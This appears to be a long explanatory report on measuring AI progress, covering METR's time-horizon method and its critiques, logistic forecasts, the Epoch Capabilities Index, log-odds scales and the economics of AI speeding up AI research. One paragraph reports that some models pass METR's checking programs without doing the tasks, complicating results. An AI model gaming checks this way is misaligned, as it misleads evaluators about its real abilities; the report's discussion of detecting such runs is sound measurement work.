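METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, which has no upper limit, whereas a percentage score is of little use once it nears 100. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Unlike the trends in chips and training compute, this trend concerns what AI systems can do.

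### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest up to about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

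1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length (an attempt of one hour and another of four give two hours).
2. The AI model, connected to software tools, attempts each task six times without help.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent.

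About four people attempted a typical task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29 per cent of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

The curve in the third step is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t the task's length in minutes. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). A model with α = 4 and β = 0.5 has a horizon of 2⁸, or 256 minutes. It would succeed on 73 per cent of attempts at 64-minute tasks and on 27 per cent at 1,024-minute tasks.

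The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can keep working. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Repeating a task also doesn't lengthen the horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR's human testers have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long experts need in their own jobs, where they already know the project.

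### From minutes to hours

The first four horizons below come from METR's table of January 2026 and the last two from its later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
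| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That is 7.7 doublings, or one every four and a half months.

The individual figures are less certain than the table suggests. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the larger 228-task suite, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals are wide. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes although the model had not changed. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. According to its research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the table's figures for late 2025 are probably somewhat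 too high. At a doubling time of four months, a 20 per cent reduction equals five to six weeks of progress.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), examines the times people took to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. METR leaves out failed attempts, but people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

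The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. As with estimates of training compute, an error that all the horizons share leaves the slope of the trend unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that grows with task length. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks look shorter than they should. If this halved the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 but did not affect GPT-4's, the true horizon would have doubled 8.7 times between the two models, once every four months instead of every four and a half.

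The most capable models are hard to measure for a different reason. They complete almost all of the tasks, and finding the 50 per cent point requires enough failures. METR therefore considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The value for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound, so it can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down. Adding longer tasks would take a lot of specialists' time, for example 3,200 hours for two timed attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks.

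Cheating also complicates the measurement. Some models satisfy the checking program without doing the task, so METR searches for suspicious runs and has several people review them. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how it treated the cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust. Counting a cheat as a success inflates the horizon, but counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly.

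### The doubling time depends on the starting year

METR's January table gives three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the fitted trend starts. The last column shows what a 12-hour horizon would grow to after one more year at each rate.

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Horizon a year after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours |
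| 2024 | 88.6 days | 208 hours |

The forecasts range from about one working week to more than five. The 10 per cent that ErnestScribbler found is small compared with this fivefold gap.

The later starting years are defensible, because models from before reasoning training may belong to a different trend. But the later trends are based on fewer models, and someone who chooses the starting year after seeing the data can pick the steepest stretch. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 the doubling time was about three and a half months, between the two shorter estimates. A doubling time of around four months seems the most reasonable summary for the period since 2023, though the six months between those two models are too short to confirm it.

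Long forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* used the seven-month figure to project AI systems 200 times as capable as GPT-5 by 2030. That takes 7.6 doublings, or about 53 months. Over the same period, a four-month doubling time would give a 10,000-fold increase in task length, though it is unclear what that would mean for capability.

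The shrinking doubling time suggests superexponential growth. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, but its own table suggests that a single exponential no longer describes the whole series well. An exponential that became steeper once, around 2024, could produce the same three numbers, and it would give no reason to expect the doubling time to keep falling.

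### Why horizons might grow exponentially

A long task consists of many steps, so a small improvement at each step can have a large effect on the whole. Sinha and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Ge and colleagues, make this argument for models carrying out a plan they have already been given. The length of plan that a model can complete may grow exponentially even as gains in accuracy per step diminish.

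Suppose a model gets each step right with probability s, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes n steps with probability sⁿ, so the length at which it succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln s

| Success per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

If each step carries the same small, independent chance of error, the number of steps a system can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles that number. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

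This explains how a seemingly small gain in accuracy can produce a large gain in task length, but not why the growth should be exponential. Exponential growth requires the error rate to halve at regular intervals, about every four months in recent years. Scaling laws don't account for that rate, because the removable prediction error takes about five years to halve even when better methods are included. Errors per step must have fallen about fifteen times as fast, so something else must have contributed. One candidate is reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Another is that models have become better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes, which the formula leaves out because it assumes that any mistake makes the task fail.

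Ord's half-life model applies the same idea to time. It assumes that a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of t = 0.32h. The 50 per cent horizon, h, should therefore be 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon for every model.

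For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was about 10.7. Compared with what a constant failure rate implies, it failed more often on short tasks, and its success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. The difference matters most for people who need reliability. For an AI system with a five-hour horizon, the half-life model predicts 99 per cent success on tasks of up to a little over four minutes, while METR's fitted curve, with a ratio of 10.7, puts the limit at seven seconds. METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

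Repeated runs suggest why the half-life model fails here. GPT-5 made six runs at each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours, a length close to its 50 per cent horizon at the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length carried the same risk of failure per minute, all six runs would have the same result on fewer than one task in ten. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same result 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs were independent. Much of the failure therefore comes from tasks that a given model can't do however many times it tries.

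Ord's explanation for the growth can still hold if each task has its own failure rate. If better training halves all of these rates at once, each model does as well on tasks of a given length as its predecessor did on tasks half as long, so the horizon still doubles. But the simple version underestimates how long models take to become reliable. At a ratio of 3.1, going from 50 to 80 per cent success on tasks of a given length takes 1.6 doublings, or about half a year at four months each. At a ratio of 10.7, it takes 3.4 doublings, or nearly 14 months.

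### The logistic curve after a year

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons up to November 2025 and placed its inflection point in June 2025. The curve can now be checked against models released since then.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point, which here falls in June. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months later, and METR put its horizon at 137 minutes at the time. The squared error of 27 means that the curve misses the 15 models by about five minutes on average, so the curve can't have been far above 137 minutes in June, and its ceiling can be at most about five hours. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026, and eleven days later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is about 12 hours. Part of the difference comes from the larger task suite of January 2026, on which GPT-5's horizon is 1.56 times as long as before. Raising the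 ceiling by the same factor brings it to about eight hours, which is still well below 12.

Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in minutes, which made this outcome likely. If a curve is wrong by a factor of two for GPT-4, which has a horizon of a few minutes, it adds around 12 to the total error, while the same proportional mistake for GPT-5 adds almost 19,000. The fit therefore depends very little on the years in which horizons went from seconds to minutes, and mostly on the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise in nearly a straight line. METR's regression on logarithms gives equal weight to equal proportional errors, which suits a question about growth rates better.

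Their more elaborate model, which multiplies a logistic curve for base models by one for reasoning, is harder to test. It places the turning point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview came out before the forecasts separate, so their long horizons aren't evidence against the model.

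Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of several equal, evenly spaced logistic curves. Such a product grows exponentially before the first turning point. After that, its percentage growth rate falls with each further turning point until growth stops. If base models and reasoning followed this simplified version, growth would have slowed after November 2024, but METR's data show the fastest growth after that date. The model they fitted avoids the conflict by letting reasoning improve faster than base models did. This flexibility makes it more realistic, but it also means that adding a third component could make the model fit almost any result.

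They write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, so the failure of the simple curve does little to undermine that goal. But it does remove the evidence that horizons had already begun to level off, leaving only their argument that the trend depends on new breakthroughs.

METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest results in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of the title says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and that some capabilities continue to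 improve exponentially. That is some evidence against a plateau from July 2026, though changing the tasks partway through a series makes earlier and later results harder to compare.

### Equal multiples and equal progress

On METR's chart, an increase from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same size as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian argue that the first increase was much easier to achieve.

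METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, the same for all 26 AI models in the data:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

They then estimated the shape of f from the data, requiring only that it never fall. In a second version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task and allowed for similarities between related tasks. In both versions, f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a task of a few minutes.

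A more flexible curve always fits the data used to draw it at least as well as a straight line does, so they tested it on tasks not used to fit it. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth. Averaged over all models, both versions of the curve did better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models of roughly GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the straight line does about as well, so the finding gives little reason to revise the recent horizons.

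When a model's success rate barely varies with task length, a small change in that rate can change its horizon greatly. For example, suppose a model succeeds on 52 per cent of one-minute tasks and 48 per cent of ten-hour tasks, with success falling evenly in between on a logarithmic scale. Its 50 per cent horizon is about 25 minutes, but an improvement of two percentage points at every length would raise it to ten hours. METR's data are much less extreme, but they are also relatively flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian find that a model with a 15-minute horizon does only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at any task length.

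Their method also gives each model an ability score, α, based on its results across all tasks. When rescaled to fit METR's axis, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² is 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. Because METR's straight line passes over the flat stretch, its chart seems to reflect general ability on the suite rather than time, although the axis is labelled in minutes and hours.

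The ability scores rise in step with METR's horizons, so the rise in the chart is not an artefact of the flat stretch. But the formula relates ability, α, to the logarithm of the horizon, so each doubling of the horizon adds a fixed amount to α. With the ratio of 10.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, each doubling multiplies the odds of success on any given task by 1.5, so a model that completed a task half the time would now complete it 60 per cent of the time. The same results therefore show exponential growth when measured in hours and linear growth when measured in ability, and neither measure is the true scale of capability.

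Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their calculations don't use release dates, so the method couldn't create a trend over time. They warn about extrapolating beyond METR's old suite, which stops at about 30 hours, because difficulty may rise more steeply or more gently after that. If 100-hour tasks were barely harder than 30-hour tasks, horizons would rise sharply with little progress in ability. If they were much harder, the horizon would appear to stall while models kept improving.

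### Other kinds of work

All of this assumes that METR's tasks resemble the work people care about. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its ordinary screen and controls, though with coarser and less reliable data than for software. It reports similar exponential trends in these fields but horizons of very different lengths, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. AI therefore has no single horizon, even if many of the separate horizons are growing.

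In some fields a time horizon may mean very little. When METR tested video understanding, the time a person needed was only weakly related to whether a model succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result from Mertens and colleagues (2026), who used thousands of evaluations in which workers assessed tasks from across the labour market. If length barely predicts success, the 52 and 48 per cent example is no longer an exaggeration, and a small gain can produce almost any doubling time, so progress in such fields needs a different measure.

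METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and results that no program can judge. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance on software tasks also dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks, since code can pass every test and still be unfit to use.

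OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses company records to estimate how often coding agents, working without help, completed real tasks for the company's researchers.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the 50 per cent horizon on this work was therefore around two hours, well below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for a model from early in the year. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

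In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far behind the benchmark trend and falling further behind. He puts the 80 per cent horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that extrapolating METR's trend gives values 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks, because a specialist can sometimes work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, but Naam points out that this doesn't explain the whole gap.

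Naam's claim about the level is well supported, but OpenAI's figures on the rate of growth are less discouraging than he suggests. Agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks in October (35 per cent) than on two- to four-hour tasks in March (23 per cent), so the length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks at 80 per cent success from June to October and finds much slower growth than the benchmark trend predicts. Both findings can be true if agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The table suggests they did, since the odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give agents as the agents improved, which would distort both comparisons.

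The widest gap is in work that depends on judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Its staff rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no program can check the choice of a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. Nobody can yet give a doubling time for these tasks because there are no earlier measurements of them.

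## Capability scores that rise by a steady number of points

Few tests of AI systems give results in hours. Researchers usually report the percentage of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly, and a percentage can't keep doubling. A score of 5 per cent reaches 100 after 4.3 doublings, and a score of 50 after one.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, the best score by an AI model rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 48 per cent in May 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that rate it would have passed 190 per cent by November, but the maximum is 100 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and OpenAI called the benchmark saturated in its announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can hardly distinguish better models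 from worse ones.

Part of the jump from 48 to 97.6 per cent came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI fixed faulty problems in June 2026, and a wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, when the record on the old version was still below 50 per cent. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the same model scored about 75 per cent on the corrected version.

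### Odds instead of percentages

Percentages make late progress look small, as in the example of o1 on AIME. This problem doesn't arise with log-odds, the quantity ln(p / (1 − p)) in METR's formula for time horizons. With p as the share of correct answers, the log-odds are −2.94 at 5 per cent, 0 at 50 per cent and 2.94 at 95 per cent, so going from 5 to 50 per cent is the same size step as going from 50 to 95 per cent. Each step multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 19.

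The odds of a correct answer, meaning the ratio of right to wrong answers, have no upper limit, so they can keep doubling. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the best score was 3.0 per cent in May 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0 per cent in September 2026, according to OpenAI's own table. The odds therefore rose from about 1:32 to 19:1, a 614-fold increase, or one doubling every seven and a half weeks on average.

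The choice between percentages and log-odds can determine whether progress seems to be slowing down. These are three results on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4.

| Model | Released | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | about 75% | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 88% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 |

Progress slowed from about 8 percentage points a month to about 3, but in log-odds it held steady at around 0.6 a month. The corrected set has only 43 problems, though. If Astra had missed one more, its log-odds would have been 3.0 and the monthly gain less than 0.4. If it had solved them all, its log-odds would have been infinite. The log-odds scale has no upper limit, but the benchmark still can't measure progress beyond a perfect score.

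### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months, and developers replace them with harder ones that older models can't do at all. As Ho and colleagues point out, the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. To follow progress over many years, they estimated the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, on one scale. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Capabilities Index, with the equation

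expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 per cent. The log-odds of the score are *a*(*C* − *D*), so each additional point of capability raises them by *a*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

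| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If capability grows by 14 points a year, scores rise from 20 to 80 per cent in 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. A benchmark may saturate quickly just because its scores rise steeply with capability.

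Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50 per cent on X, model B scores 73 per cent on X and 27 per cent on Y, and model C scores 50 per cent on Y. Scores of 27, 50 and 73 per cent correspond to log-odds of −1, 0 and 1. Dividing the differences in log-odds by the slope puts B 10 points above A and C 10 points above B, so C is 20 points above A.

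Real scores are less consistent, so a program looks for the values that fit them best overall. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They gave the program no release dates or training compute, so the rise they found over time is not built into the method. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model.

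A single score doesn't show which tasks a model is especially good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Which company leads can therefore depend on how many coding tests the index includes.

The equation doesn't fix the scale either. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving the slopes leaves every predicted score unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5's score is 66 per cent higher than GPT-4's on the first scale and 19 per cent on the second. A doubling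 time for the index would be meaningless, because it depends on the ratio of two scores, and that ratio changes with the choice of zero.

### Fourteen points a year

On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. These scores can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data, and its table of 1 September 2026 lists GPT-4 at 126.2. Epoch AI reports a linear rise of 14 points a year starting in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

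GPT-6 Astra provides a small test of that line, which Epoch AI fitted to 13 record-setting models released up to June 2026. Extended to Astra's release date, the line gives 165.3, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, well within that interval. A three-month forecast is an easy test, but a levelling-off or a sudden jump over the summer could have shown up in the score. The line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027.

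Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the index's acceleration to April 2024. Epoch AI puts the rise at about 8 points a year before then and 15 after, and notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, because the first ones came out five months after the estimated break. Epoch AI's table shows that the scores of other models also began rising faster. The best non-reasoning score hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose 11 points by February 2025, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI reports a rise of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, but it fits a single line through the whole period, which hides the change. The early scores are uncertain, however. GPT-4's 90 per cent interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1,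 so some of the apparent lack of progress in the first year may be measurement error.

The mix of tests may also have contributed. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers have trained their newer models in. An index that adds more and more of these tests will show faster progress than one with a constant mix. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that the index left out models from before 2023, so there was no evidence that it could continue once today's benchmarks are saturated. Epoch AI later extended the series back to December 2021 but advises caution with the values from before 2023.

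Changing the tests can even make a trend appear to reverse. On 1 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 on its Intelligence Index. Days later it revised the index, and the same model scored 53. In November PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, led the ranking with 65. Comparing only the 66 and the 65 would suggest that Anthropic's models had got slightly worse.

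### The same scores as an exponential

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, and says that in theory an increase from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the equation, and the equation can be written another way. Define u = e^C and v = e^D. Then

expected score = u^a / (u^a + v^a)

This gives the same predictions for every model and benchmark, so no benchmark result can show that C is the true capability and u is not. Both rank the models in the same order, but if C rises in a straight line, u rises exponentially.

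The new scale, u (e raised to the power of the score), also has no natural rate of growth. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, so u doubled every 15 months. On Epoch AI's scale, they gain 14 points a year, so u doubles every 18 days. Most of this difference comes from the size of the unit each scale uses.

The next table shows three models on three scales. The ARC-AGI column uses the slope and difficulty given above. The last column assumes that task length doubles every five points, which is roughly the relationship between METR's time horizon and the index when Epoch AI launched the index.

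| Model | Index | Expected ARC-AGI score | Task length (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 2% | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 72% | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 99% | 302 |

The same underlying estimates show progress leveling off when plotted as ARC-AGI scores, rising steadily on the index, and rapidly accelerating when measured by task length. Whether AI progress appears "exponential" therefore depends on the unit. The description is informative about the world only if the unit has meaning outside the test, as hours, dollars and error rates do.

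### What a point is worth

Many readers take the straight line as evidence that progress is steady rather than explosive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in August 2026 that each additional point may correspond to multiplying task length or revenue by a constant factor. Steady gains on the index would then mean exponential growth in what people can do with AI or will pay for it.

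There is some evidence of this for task length. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models that METR had measured to fit the relationship

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

and checked it on the rest. It explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85), while the median for individual benchmarks was 62 per cent. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold annually and doubles about every four months. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, since METR's horizons nearly match the ability scores from its own tests. One set of tests mostly confirms another, and both contain a lot of programming.

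Converting a straight line into an exponential also magnifies its errors. Ho and colleagues' 95 per cent interval for the trend, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, becomes an elevenfold range in task length over the three years to October 2028, from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion rate is uncertain as well. At five points per doubling, GPT-5's horizon would have been 29 times GPT-4's, but METR measured a ratio of about 61, which implies four points per doubling.

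The evidence for revenue is weaker. In the OpenAI charts mentioned earlier, revenue triples every year. If the index rises 14 points in the same time, each point goes with about 8 per cent more revenue, compared with tasks 15 per cent longer if task length doubles every five points. But a company's revenue also depends on its prices, its competitors and how many customers have heard of it, so the 8 per cent can't be read as the effect of one point.

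The equation also implies that error rates fall exponentially when scores rise steadily. Once a model's score is well above a benchmark's difficulty, each additional point cuts its share of wrong answers by a constant percentage. At 14 points a year, the error rate halves about every three months on ARC-AGI and every seven months on WeirdML. These rates would matter outside the benchmarks if people used models for similar work.

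An index score doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its staff's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it sets for employees. If usefulness jumps once a model passes that standard, a point gained there could raise usefulness far more than a point anywhere else, and usefulness would not grow by the same multiple with each point.

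If each additional point on the index multiplies task length by the same factor, a straight line on the index means that task length is growing exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Superexponential growth would then make the index bend upwards, which it hasn't visibly done since September 2024. But if the factor rises with each point, the index could stay straight while task length grew superexponentially, and only measuring task length in hours would show it.

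### Which accelerations don't depend on the scale

A gradual acceleration can appear or disappear with a change of scale, as it does when a straight line becomes an exponential. An abrupt one can't. Let f be any smooth, increasing conversion of the index s into another unit. Then

rate of growth of f(s) = f′(s) × rate of growth of s

where f′(s) is how much the new unit gains per point at that level. It has practically the same value just before and just after a sudden change. If the index starts to rise 90 per cent faster overnight, every such conversion of it does too. At five points per doubling, a change from 8 to 15 points a year shortens the doubling time of task length from seven and a half months to four.

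This makes the break of April 2024 better evidence of a real change than any smooth curve, if the break was abrupt and a change in the tests didn't cause it. METR's time horizons only partly confirm the break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the horizons before looking for a break, so if each point on the index multiplied the horizon by a constant, both series would break at the same time and by the same proportion. Epoch AI found that the horizons accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024 and the index by 90 per cent in April. With so few models the two estimates may still be compatible, but they don't show that the multiple stayed constant.

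The date when AI reaches a given level of capability doesn't depend on the scale. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. OpenAI's best models had passed that level between early February and early March, so Moonshot was about five months behind. The gap would be the same if Epoch AI published e^s instead of the score s. Likewise, if capability followed Ord's hyperbolic curve and passed every level before some fixed date, it would do so on every scale.

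Researchers can also measure acceleration directly in a unit that doesn't come from the tests, such as the time research takes. For example, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

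## Whether AI that does AI research makes progress accelerate

METR estimates that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. This effect could compound, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky thinks the key issue is the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

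### The feedback equation

The knowledge production function, dA/dt = c L^λ A^φ, can express this argument. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour, and suppose AI systems do all the research. If a new method halves the computing that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. L is then proportional to A, which gives

dA/dt = k A^(λ + φ)

This is Ord's equation with p = λ + φ. The percentage growth rate is kA^(λ + φ − 1), so as A rises, the rate falls if λ + φ is below 1, stays constant if it equals 1 and rises if it is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

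| λ + φ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 4 years | 23 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 7 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days |

Good's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from automation alone. In the first row, machines do all the research and progress still slows down, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

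When φ is below 1, the condition λ + φ > 1 is the same as λ / (1 − φ) > 1. That ratio is the return to research. If research effort grows steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of ideas divided by the growth rate of effort, so economists can estimate it without knowing λ and φ separately. Figures from Bloom and colleagues give a return of about 1/3 for the US economy and about 5 for computer chips. With a return of about 5, transistor density would grow explosively if the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to it and they could also build the factories.

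*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the return for AI software at about 1, which is the dividing line. It takes algorithmic efficiency to grow threefold a year, and research effort to grow threefold too, since staff and chips have both grown at roughly that pace. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

Neither growth rate is well known. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold in the studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Staff counts include people who do no research, and developers publish almost nothing about how much computing they use to run AI researchers. Staff and computing also grew together, so the historical record can't show what would happen if AI labour grew while computing did not. Cunningham and colleagues add that earlier studies of software found no acceleration from ideas building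 on ideas alone (φ above 1), so any acceleration has to come from AI doing the research.

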